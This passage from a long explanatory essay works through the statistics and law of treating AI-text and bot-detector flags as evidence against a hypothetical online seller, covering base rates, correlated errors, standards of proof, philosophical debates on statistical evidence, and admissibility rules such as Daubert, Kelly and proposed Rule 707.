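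Trained people make similar mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening in which 1% of the women have cancer. A mammogram catches 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive once have cancer, yet physicians have mistakenly put the figure at 80%. Thompson and Schumann (1987) cited earlier experiments in which people judged whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer and gave too little weight to how many of each there were.

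Defendants can make the opposite mistake of dismissing a flag as worthless. The flag raised the probability that the seller runs a bot from 2% to 64.7%, which is a good reason to investigate further, even if her lawyer points out that the detector also flagged 9,800 humans.

### How accurate the detector has to be

By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio a regulator needs is the target odds divided by the prior odds. At a 2% base rate, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the ratio must be above 49 for the probability of a violation to exceed 50%. Reaching 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a ratio of 19 × 49 = 931.

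With a true positive rate of 90%, a ratio of 931 requires a false positive rate below about 0.097%. Catching more bots barely relaxes this limit, since even a detector that caught every bot would need a false positive rate below 0.107%.

Showing that a rate is this low takes a lot of testing. If a detector makes no errors on $n$ independent humans, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about $3/n$. This *rule of three* comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no errors at a true rate of $p$, to 5%, which gives $n \approx 3/p$. To show that the rate is below 0.097%, a vendor must test the detector on about 3,100 humans without an error, or on about 4,900 if it makes one error.

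An adequate detector could easily fail such a test. One with an actual false-positive rate of 0.05% would have a 79% chance of flagging at least one of 3,100 humans, so a sensible vendor would plan for a much larger sample. PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, noted in an addendum to its report on forensic science that a study's size affects the upper bound on the error rate. The browsing-agent studies, with at most 56 human participants, are far too small.

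The people whose writing is used to measure a detector's false positive rate also have to resemble the people the regulator will test. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the thresholds of several freely available detectors to give a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. They then ran their main detector, an open model from Pangram, on web pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. With a false positive rate of 28.5%, the positive predictive value in the running example would be 6%.

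Their results for Pangram's commercial detector were far better. It flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, about 0.01%, which is well below 0.097% even after allowing for sampling error. So a detector can be as accurate as a regulator needs on some kinds of human text. But these were web pages with at least 500 characters of text. A regulator would still need the equivalent figure for the accounts of small sellers, whose messages are short.

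Visokay and colleagues also found that the open model's errors clustered within websites, probably because page templates triggered them. Sellers also use templates, so a test on 3,100 posts by thirty sellers is much weaker than a test on one post from each of 3,100 sellers, even though the rule of three gives the same bound for both.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose the regulator runs a second detector, with the same error rates, on the 27,800 flagged accounts. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second flags 16,200 of the 18,000 bots and only 98 of the 9,800 humans. An account flagged by both then has a 99.4% probability of being a bot.

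But suppose the second detector often makes the same mistakes as the first. Say it flags 30% of the humans the first wrongly flagged and 95% of the bots the first flagged. That leaves 17,100 bots and 2,940 humans, so the probability that an account flagged by both is a bot is only 85.3%. The second flag's likelihood ratio is now 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, instead of 90, because it depends on how the second detector performs on accounts the first has already flagged.

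Both situations occur in practice. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, with Binoculars, a zero-shot detector. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Independent errors would have produced 5,422 joint flags, so the independence assumption held well on this human text. But the detectors still both flagged about 0.3% of the pages, three times the rate the running example allows for a 95% probability of a violation.

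Older detectors did much worse on the TOEFL essays from the 2023 study of non-native writers. Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?* that all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 human-written essays. Their average false positive rate was 61.3%, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most about three essays. The 18 essays were unusually predictable, so all seven detectors could flag a writer of plain English for the same reason.

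Detectors from the same company may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. On a benchmark of AI texts, Pangram's commercial detector and its open model tended to miss the same texts (a correlation of 0.43). Visokay and colleagues left the commercial detector out of their main estimates to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

Courts have faced this problem before. In 1999 a pediatrician told an English jury that the chance of two sudden infant deaths in an affluent family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared a figure of about 1 in 8,500 for one death, as though the two deaths were independent. The jury wrongly convicted the mother, Sally Clark. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, cites a similar case. In *Wilson v. State* (2002), a Maryland court ruled that it was an error to admit multiplied probabilities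 about two infant deaths in one family.

A regulator also has to report negative test results. If the second detector is independent and does not flag the account, the probability that the account is a bot drops from 64.7% to 15.6%. An investigator who tries several detectors and mentions only the one that flagged the account has hidden evidence in the seller's favor.

### Many chances to be flagged

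The same problem arises when one detector checks many posts. Suppose the regulator flags an account if any of its posts is flagged. With 200 posts per account and the earlier error rate of 0.1% per post, this rule would flag 18% of humans. Even if it caught every bot, its likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.18, or about 5.5, while the detector's ratio for a single post could be 900. At a 2% base rate, a flagged account would then have only a 10% chance of being a bot.

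Requiring many flagged posts is better than relying on one, but the regulator can't multiply their likelihood ratios as if the flags were independent. If the seller writes every post in the same sales language, one quirk of her style could cause 150 false flags. Running the same detector on the same posts again adds no evidence.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how badly intuition can fail when a system checks many signals. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, the chance is 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts per million innocent people.

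Something similar could happen to the supplement seller. An investigator might notice that she posts at 4 a.m., replies within seconds, never makes typing errors and uses a portrait that looks like a stock photo, then calculate how rarely all four occur together. But the investigator needs to know how often an innocent account would have any combination of traits that would have seemed equally suspicious. That is hard to estimate unless the investigator wrote down what would count as suspicious before looking at the account.

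### Screening everyone or testing a suspect

The running example screens accounts at random, but many cases would begin with a complaint. Suppose one in five accounts with complaints like those about the supplement seller is a bot. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises the probability to 95.7%, compared with 64.7% for the same detector in the general scan.

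This calculation assumes that the complaints and the detector's flag are separate evidence. If customers complained because her messages sounded like ChatGPT, and the detector also scores wording, then the regulator is partly counting the same evidence twice. The calculation also assumes that the detector's false positive rate holds for people who attract complaints. Detectors may well mistake the same people for bots as customers do. If the detector flags 10% of these people instead of 1%, the probability of a violation falls from 95.7% to 69.2%.

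Forensic statisticians have argued for over two decades about whether a DNA match is weaker evidence if the police found the suspect by searching a database. According to Pollanen, Stockmarr argued that searching makes a coincidental match more likely, while Balding held that the likelihood ratio is the same however the police found the match. Pollanen's answer is that coincidental DNA matches are so rare that a larger database barely weakens a match as evidence, whereas screening on many loose criteria produces many false matches. A scan that wrongly flags 9,800 people is clearly the second kind of search. A regulator should therefore say how an account came to its attention, because a reader who sees only the flag cannot tell whether the probability of a violation is closer to 64.7% or 95.7%.

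### Where a base rate could come from

The most direct way to find a base rate is to pick accounts at random and investigate each one thoroughly. This is expensive, and if 2% of accounts are bots, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten.

A cheaper method uses the detector's own flags and corrects for its errors. If the detector flags a share $q$ of all accounts, with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, the base rate is

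$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

In the running example, $q$ is 2.78%, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 2%. But when bots are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate $f$. If $f$ were really 2%, the same 27,800 flags would imply a base rate of 0.89% and a positive predictive value of only 28.7%. If $f$ were 2.78%, every flag could be a false positive.

Visokay and colleagues applied this correction with different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, a group that includes many small businesses. Their estimate is the best evidence here on how common AI text is, but it can't serve as the base rate for the supplement account, because many people who run their own accounts also use AI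 to write.

Even for a fixed group of people and a clear rule, the estimated prior depends heavily on the detection tool. Isley and colleagues found that the share of 2025 applicants with at least one flagged essay ranged from 46% under Pangram's strict label to 76% under GPTZero's loosest. Those shares correspond to prior odds of 0.85 and 3.1, so switching tools would change the posterior odds by a factor of more than three.

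The parties will also disagree about which group's base rate to use. The seller's lawyer will want the rate for all accounts, while the regulator will prefer the rate for accounts that sell supplements, answer at all hours and have drawn complaints. A narrower group fits the case better but contains fewer accounts whose true status is known, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how narrow the group should be.

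An expert can avoid the dispute over how common bots are by reporting only the likelihood ratio, the approach Cuellar (2025) takes to forensic evidence in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*. A witness would testify only that the flag is 90 times as probable if the account is a bot as if it isn't. This is honest, but whoever decides the case still needs a rough base rate. A judge who takes "90 times" to mean 90-to-1 odds that the account is a bot has unknowingly assumed that half of all such accounts are bots.

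### What "98% AI" means

Many detectors display a percentage that can be mistaken for the probability the regulator wants. Schnell points out that it may instead be a rescaled model score, a percentile, a measure of similarity, or the share of sentences that look machine-written. A text that scores 98% on that last measure could still contain a few human sentences, and the score would not measure how sure the detector was.

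Even a properly calibrated probability depends on the base rate in the vendor's data. Suppose a vendor calibrated its detector on equal numbers of bots and humans, and 98% of the accounts that scored "98%" were bots. Because the prior odds were even, the 49-to-1 odds at that score mean its likelihood ratio is 49. Among the regulator's million accounts, the prior odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives even odds, so an account that scores "98%" has a 50% chance of being a bot.

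The score can still be more useful than the flag. The likelihood ratio of 90 is an average over every account above the threshold, and an account that barely crossed it usually gives weaker evidence than one far above. If the vendor publishes how often bots and humans receive each score, the regulator can calculate a likelihood ratio for the seller's score. No score for ordinary prose justifies certainty because, as Schnell notes, a probability of 100% would require a text that no human could have written.

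### From automation to a violation

All of these figures are probabilities that the account is a bot. To get the probability of a violation, the regulator has to multiply by the chance of each remaining element of the violation, given the ones before it. Suppose the detector's evidence implies a 94.8% chance that an account is a bot, and there is an 80% chance that the operator of such a bot had the intent that California's BOT Act requires. Even if the other elements are certain, the probability of a violation is about 76%. Under a law with no intent requirement, such as the proposed AB 410, it would be 94.8% on the same assumptions.

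## Whether a high probability is enough to find someone liable

Suppose a regulator has done its arithmetic properly and puts the chance of a violation at 76%. Whether it can now penalize the supplement seller depends on the *standard of proof*, which is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding against someone. US law mostly uses three standards:

- *Preponderance of the evidence* requires that a claim be more likely true than false. It governs most civil cases.
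- *Clear and convincing evidence* is more demanding. Courts have required it for deportation and, traditionally, for fraud.
- *Beyond a reasonable doubt* is the standard for criminal convictions.

A penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law is civil, and the state's Evidence Code makes preponderance of the evidence the default standard of proof in civil cases. If that standard is read as a probability above 50%, 76% would meet it. An account flagged in the scan of a million accounts has a 64.7% chance of being a bot, which would also be enough if automation were the only thing to prove.

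The leading decision on the standard of proof in US federal agency hearings is the Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had found that a fund manager broke antifraud rules and had permanently barred him from working with any investment adviser. He argued that the SEC needed clear and convincing evidence because the sanction was so severe and the evidence of intent might be circumstantial. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs formal agency hearings, requires only a preponderance of the evidence. It did not decide whether the Constitution requires more, because the manager had not made that argument.

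The dissenters pointed out that a criminal fine requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, though it is often far lighter than a lifetime ban from one's profession. They also thought a finding of fraud should require the stronger proof that courts had traditionally required. A seller accused under the BOT Act, which requires knowing deception, could make the same argument about fraud, but it would probably fail because the U.S. Supreme Court later applied the preponderance standard to private securities-fraud suits too, in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983).

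Courts rarely express the higher standards of proof as numbers, and judges disagree about the numbers when asked. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 1, which hardly any evidence could reach. More than two thirds put it at 0.95 or lower.

Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) describes a Swedish parking case in which the court said what probability would be enough to convict. An officer had noted the positions of the air valves on two wheels of a parked car and found them unchanged more than an hour later. The driver said he had left and come back to the same space. The court put the chance that both valves would return to their old positions at 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 144, and held that this left a reasonable doubt. It said that four matching valves, at 1 in 20,736,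 would have been enough to convict. But a car's wheels don't turn independently, so even the figure of 1 in 144 was doubtful. It would also be the prosecutor's fallacy to read that figure as the chance that the driver's story was true.

### When a European fine is a criminal charge

All EU countries have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 gives anyone facing a "criminal charge" extra protection, including the presumption of innocence, and a government can't avoid this by calling its penalty administrative. In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about military discipline, the European Court of Human Rights said it would consider how national law classifies the offense, the nature of the offense, and the severity of the penalty the person risks. The national classification is only a starting point, because either of the other two factors can make the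 charge criminal.

A rule that applies to the public at large, backed by a penalty meant to punish and deter, usually counts as criminal. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the court treated a fine of 60 marks for careless driving as criminal. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), it did the same for a EUR 6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed on a company for price-fixing. Fines under the AI Act must be dissuasive and can reach EUR 15 million, so they would very likely count as criminal too. The supplement seller's fine probably would as well, even though its maximum is about EUR 6,000.

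If the fine is criminal in this sense, the authority has to prove its case, and the accused gets the benefit of any doubt. But the Convention does not set a required probability of guilt, and it leaves the weighing of evidence largely to national courts. *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) allows legal presumptions against an accused person, within reasonable limits that take into account what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defense. A law that presumed automation from a flag would therefore not automatically be unlawful, but it would be hard to defend if an ordinary seller had no realistic way to rebut the presumption.

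*Menarini* also allows an administrative authority to impose such a fine itself, provided that a court with full jurisdiction can review it. In a detector case, this should mean that the court can question the detector's result, not only check that the authority followed its own procedure.

### Buses, gatecrashers and a yellow car

Even where the standard is only "more likely than not", courts have been reluctant to hold someone liable on probability alone. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car. She could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". The Rapid Transit company had the sole franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had buses leaving at 12:45 and 1:15. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld it in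 *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). The court reasoned that a private or chartered bus could have been using the street, and that it was not enough that the "mathematical chances" might favor Smith.

The court said that a preponderance requires actual belief in the claim, based on the evidence, even if some doubt remains. Believing that a claim is likely is not quite the same as believing it, so a judge who took the court literally could accept the regulator's 64.7% figure and still find for the supplement seller.

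Nobody gave statistics in Smith's case, but later writers added them. In Tribe's version, a blue bus runs someone down, and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Most people are reluctant to make the company pay because of that figure alone. Yet courts accept eyewitnesses who are wrong more than a fifth of the time. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares testimony from a witness who is right about 70% of the time and identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's with evidence that the company owns 70% of the buses. The chance of error is the same, but the law will generally accept only the witness.

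The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a related puzzle in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody issued tickets. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. If that probability is enough for the organizers to win against one spectator, it is enough to win against all thousand, including the 499 who paid. A regulator that penalizes flagged accounts has the same problem. If a probability of 64.7% is enough to penalize one flagged account, it is enough to penalize all 27,800, including the 9,800 that belong to humans.

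A prosecutor in Los Angeles tried to use such odds to identify robbers. Witnesses had seen a white woman with a blond ponytail run from a robbery and leave in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. The prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume a frequency for each trait:

| Trait | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
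| Man with a mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these gives 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both, but the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). Janet had not appealed. The prosecution had produced no evidence for any of the frequencies. It had also multiplied them as if they were independent, even though many men with beards also have mustaches.

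The court then showed how little the figure would prove even if it were right. If there are 12 million couples who could have been there, the expected number with all six traits is one. Under the usual formula for rare events, the chance of no such couple is $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%, and the chance of exactly one is also 36.8%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. At least one such couple must exist if the witnesses were right, so the chance that there is another is

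$$\frac{1-2e^{-1}}{1-e^{-1}}=\frac{e-2}{e-1}\approx 41.8\%$$

The court's other objection, which better data would not have answered, was that the calculation assumed the witnesses saw the robbers clearly and the robbers wore no disguise. Nobody can reliably quantify the risk that either assumption was wrong, and the court feared that jurors would give too much weight to the number they did have. A detector's error rate similarly leaves out the chance that an investigator scored the wrong messages or attributed someone else's messages to the seller.

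Tribe shared this fear. At Alfred Dreyfus's trial for treason in 1899, prosecution witnesses used elaborate but nonsensical calculations about word lengths and letter positions to attribute a document to him. Tribe cites a historian's report that neither Dreyfus's lawyer nor the government's representative understood any of them, but that the judges were impressed anyway. A screen that reads "98% AI" is easier to follow, but a judge who doesn't know what the percentage measures is not much better able to evaluate it.

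### What a bare probability may lack

The prosecutor in Collins made mistakes, so that case alone can't show what is wrong with relying on a *correct* probability. In a cleaner example from the philosopher Thomson, two men independently try to kill a third. One fires 95 shotgun pellets and the other fires 5. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. The first man is 95% likely to have killed the victim, yet convicting him of murder on that ground seems wrong, even though he is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

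Thomson argues that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says that a cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. The share of red cabs in town has no such connection to the color of the cab in the accident. Without that connection, a jury that reaches the right verdict is merely lucky, and she thinks it unjust to impose liability that way. Statistics can have this connection, however. If an employer's workforce differs sharply from the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both the gap and the rejection of a particular applicant.

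Enoch and colleagues instead test whether a belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who holds one ticket in a huge lottery doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, because the odds would have been the same had it won. They do know once they read the winning numbers in a newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally misprint them, because the newspaper would probably have printed their number had they won. The 70% market share fails this test because it would be the same whichever company's bus caused the harm, whereas the eyewitness would probably have given a different answer had it been another company's bus.

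Enoch and colleagues don't think the law should care for its own sake whether evidence is sensitive. They ask readers to choose which of two criminal justice systems their children will live under, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Their legal argument is about incentives and adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose 98% of spectators are gatecrashers and the courts convict on that figure. A spectator will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him almost no reason to buy one. Where this problem doesn't arise or other considerations outweigh it, they see no practical reason to reject statistical evidence.

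In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith argues that sensitivity is the wrong test. If a witness secretly planned to blame the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw, her testimony is insensitive, but a court with no reason to doubt her can properly rely on it. Smith also describes a riot in which looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop and one customer pays for his. The police catch Joe with one of the televisions. If Joe stole it on impulse, the evidence is sensitive, because without the theft he would have had no television and the police would have had nothing against him. Yet a 99% statistic still seems a bad reason to convict him. A court also can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

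Smith suggests asking whether an error would need explaining. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. If the market share points to the wrong company, the bus just came from the other 30%, and no further explanation is needed. Evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. Smith would require normic support as well as a high probability, and he would apply the test to all the evidence together, not to each item.

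The philosopher Georgi Gardiner developed a related view based on *relevant alternatives*. On this view, evidence proves a claim if it rules out the other explanations that deserve to be taken seriously, and a stricter standard of proof requires it to rule out more remote ones. The market share does nothing to rule out a bus from another company.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a condition called *safety*, which requires, roughly, that the finding could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. I find no sign that any of these tests has become a legal rule.

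### Reasons to accept the probability

One reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. An eyewitness is useful only because people usually see what they think they see, and Tribe himself concedes the general point. Thomson answers that a court can use statistics to decide how much to trust a causal connection, but that this is different from having no causal connection at all.

A stronger reply is that refusing to penalize accounts on a high probability causes more mistakes. In the scan of a million accounts, penalizing every flagged account would punish 9,800 humans, while penalizing none would leave 18,000 bots unpunished. If both errors count equally, as they seem to under the preponderance standard, penalizing every flagged account is the more accurate policy. Anyone who objects has to explain why punishing a human is worse than missing a bot. That belief is reasonable, but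 it is an argument for a higher standard of proof, and it would apply to eyewitness testimony as well.

Tribe gives a more practical reason to ask for more than a high probability. He thinks decisions like the one in Smith's case make sense if courts are requiring the party who needs individualized proof to either produce it or explain why it is missing. A regulator that can demand records from the social network or the seller would struggle to explain why its only evidence was a detector's flag.

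DNA is the hardest case for people who distrust statistics. Smith lists convictions in Tennessee, Ohio and California that rested on little or nothing besides a *cold hit*, a DNA match that police find by searching a database with no suspect in mind. His own test would block these convictions, because an innocent person can match by chance and no further explanation is needed. He accepts that readers could take this as a reason to doubt either the convictions or his test.

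Sensitivity gives the opposite answer. Enoch and colleagues note that if the defendant had not committed the crime, his DNA would probably not have been at the scene. Offenders can also rarely know in advance whether such evidence will match them, so relying on it doesn't weaken their incentive to obey the law. Thomson's account can accommodate a very rare match too. She imagines a killer with a combination of features so unusual that only one living man is likely to have it. Evidence that the killer had those features is then evidence about that man. A detector's flag is far less specific when the same scan flags 9,800 humans.

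### Applying the tests to detectors

None of these writers discusses bot detectors, so applying their tests to the supplement seller means extending them. The detector's flag resembles the eyewitness's testimony, rather than the Blue Bus Company's market share, in that it was based on her own messages and would probably have been different for most human sellers. The base rate used in the calculation does resemble the market share, because it describes other accounts and would be the same whoever ran hers.

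Two cases can produce nearly the same probability from very different evidence. If a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 0.1% of humans, and 2% of accounts are bots, a flagged account has a 94.8% chance of being a bot. If it instead wrongly flags 4.5% of humans, and half the accounts are bots, the chance is 95.2%. Someone who looks only at the final probability should treat the cases alike. But an innocent seller is 45 times as likely to be flagged in the second case, and much more of the evidence against her is about what other people do. The first case does better on the sensitivity test, and I would also prefer it if I had to defend the finding to her.

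Detectors can also produce different kinds of results. The table compares a score based on writing style, a behavioral fingerprint from one browsing session, and a match to a watermark, which is a hidden pattern a generator places in its output.

| Result | Would it probably have differed for a human? | Whom or what does it describe? | Would a false result need a special explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
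| Style-based text score | For most people, but not for those who naturally write predictable prose | Anyone who writes this way | Usually not |
| Fingerprint of one session | Yes, if it records something humans can't do | Whoever or whatever controlled that session | Often |
| Watermark match | Almost certainly, if a human composed the text | Text from a particular generator | Not if it matched by chance |

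**The text score** is the weakest of these. If the seller writes plain, repetitive sales English, the detector might have flagged messages she wrote herself, as happened to some of the TOEFL writers. Thomson could accept a causal connection between machine writing and the score, since machine writing tends to be predictable, but a plain human style produces the same result. Under Smith's test, a false flag could be explained simply by the way she writes. A regulator can partly check this by running the detector on messages she wrote before chatbots were available. If it flags those as well, the original flag is very weak evidence against her.

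The incentive argument also applies to someone whose natural style triggers the detector. If a flag is enough for a penalty, she risks the same penalty whether or not she uses a bot. Her easiest protection might be to label herself a bot, which would mislead the customers the law is supposed to inform.

**A behavioral fingerprint** can be much stronger evidence. Nobody types as fast as the agent Manus did in the FP-Agent experiment, so a human could leave the same record only if some tool inserted the text for her, which investigators can check. A pointer that hardly moves is weaker evidence of an agent, because it can also be normal for a blind seller using a screen reader. A classifier's overall score doesn't show which kind of behavior produced it, so the regulator should ask for the underlying measurements. The regulator also has to connect the session to the seller's account. Under the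 BOT Act, it must show that substantially all of the account's activity is automated, and one automated session doesn't show that.

**A watermark match** is closest to DNA evidence. The generator put the pattern there, which provides the causal connection Thomson requires, and human-written text would almost certainly lack it. Smith's test is harder to apply. If the match could be a coincidence, his objection to cold hits applies here too. At a false match rate of one in a million, scanning each of the 980,000 human accounts once would produce about one false match on average.

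But a watermark is also like a logo, because someone added it deliberately. Smith discusses *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), in which a Michigan appeals court accepted a truck's yellow paint and Hertz logo as initial proof that Hertz owned or controlled it. About 10% of such trucks belonged to others. Smith thinks the logo arguably gives normic support, because if Hertz didn't own a truck with its logo, that would call for an explanation. I think the logo is the better comparison when the regulator already has other reasons to suspect the seller, and the cold hit is better when the regulator found her by scanning everyone.

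If liability depends on whether the *account* is automated, neither the text score nor the watermark can refute a seller who says that she read and sent each message herself. In Thomson's cab example, the driver's testimony that she saw a cab is individualized evidence that a cab caused the accident, but not that a red one did. Similarly, a perfect watermark match is good evidence that a machine wrote the messages, but not that software sent them.

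## Getting a detector's result accepted as evidence

A court must decide whether a detector's flag is *admissible* before weighing it. Evidence is admissible if the decision-maker may consider it. The admitted evidence is sufficient if, taken together, it meets the standard of proof. A judge might properly admit a flag that leaves only a 29% chance that the supplement account is a bot. If the judge excludes a report, the regulator can't use it to meet the standard of proof, even if it puts the chance at 99%.

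Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Almost any detector's result meets this test, even when the detector is bad. For example, TMR RoBERTa flagged human Kazakh passages more often than machine ones, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.64, so its flag on such text is relevant but slightly favors the accused.

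### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Expert evidence in US federal courts must also satisfy Rule 702. The expert's knowledge must help the decision-maker, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each condition. Before then, many courts had left these conditions for the jury to weigh, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules.

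The usual criteria for reliability come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court listed five considerations: testing, peer review, error rate, standards for using the technique, and general acceptance. The Court called the inquiry flexible, so a technique can fail one of these and still be admitted.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle than changes to the model, because outsiders can test a secret detector by giving it texts of known origin and counting its errors. If the regulator scored the supplement account with a later release than the one researchers tested, someone has to show that the old results still apply. If the vendor has since retired the release that produced the flag, nobody can rerun the messages on it.

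Peer review helps less than one might expect from the number of papers on detectors. Reviewers can check a study's design but not training data that the vendor has never released, and the product has often changed by the time a paper appears.

A good detector's strongest point is its *error rate*, for which *Daubert* sets no maximum. But the rate has to apply to the people and texts in the case, and Workado's advertised 98% accuracy shows why a vendor's number shouldn't be taken on trust. The rate also has to apply to the rule the investigator used, so a rate per post isn't sufficient if a single flagged post was enough to flag the whole account.

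The technique also needs *standards* for its operation. Somebody decided how many of the seller's messages to score, whether to leave the page menus in, and whether "mixed" counted as a flag. A regulator can largely fix this weakness itself by writing a protocol for these choices before it opens any cases.

*General acceptance* is the hardest factor to satisfy. Many schools use text detectors, but this shows only that customers accept them. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told Furman's committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The seller's lawyer will quote her, but she was talking about images, and the commercial Pangram detector's very low error rate on old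 web pages is a good reason not to extend her pessimism to all text.

A judge applying these factors could reasonably admit one detector and exclude another. The strongest candidate for admission is a fixed version that outsiders have tested on similar accounts. A screenshot reading "98% AI" would fail nearly every factor, and an expert who merely vouches for it adds little. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

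### California courts and agency hearings

A case under California's BOT Act would normally be heard in state court, where *People v. Kelly* (1976), not *Daubert*, governs evidence from new scientific techniques. *Kelly* requires general acceptance among the relevant scientists, a qualified witness, and correct procedures in the particular case. Under *Daubert*, general acceptance is only one of five factors.

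*Kelly* was about voiceprints, which were supposed to identify a speaker from a visual pattern of recorded speech. The prosecution's only witness on whether scientists accepted the technique was a police officer who had built his career on it, and the court held that his testimony was not enough. A detector company's chief scientist would face the same objection.

Excluding the detector's result may matter less in a case like this than in a criminal trial. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. The judge who rules on the objection will therefore usually also decide the case, and will already have seen the result.

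Agencies often apply looser rules of evidence than courts do. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets a hearing officer receive any oral or documentary evidence unless it is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. But a sanction must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", so the parties argue about a detector's reliability at the end of the case, when the agency weighs the evidence, rather than at the start.

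*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) suggests that an agency may sometimes rely on expert evidence even when the underlying data are withheld. At Biestek's disability hearing, a vocational expert testified about how many jobs he could still do. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she declined to hand over because they were confidential. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from being substantial evidence. A regulator could cite the case to defend using a detector whose vendor won't release its test data. It is a fairly weak precedent for that purpose, because Biestek was claiming a benefit rather than resisting a fine, and the Court left open the possibility that a refusal could discredit an expert in a particular case.

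California's agency hearings also admit evidence freely, but hearsay can't support a finding by itself if the other side objects in time. The detector's output may not count as hearsay, because in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a red-light camera case, the state's Supreme Court held that images and data a machine generates automatically are not hearsay. But the output means very little without the detector's error rate, and a letter from the vendor stating that rate is hearsay.

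### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 regulates witnesses. If an investigator pastes the seller's messages into a website and hands over the printout, it isn't clear that the rule applies, because nobody has given an expert opinion. A certificate under Rule 902(13) can authenticate the printout, but it proves only that the software produced that result.

The Advisory Committee proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards whenever a human giving the same conclusion would. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". The Standing Committee, which oversees changes to the federal rules, approved the draft for publication in June 2025, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

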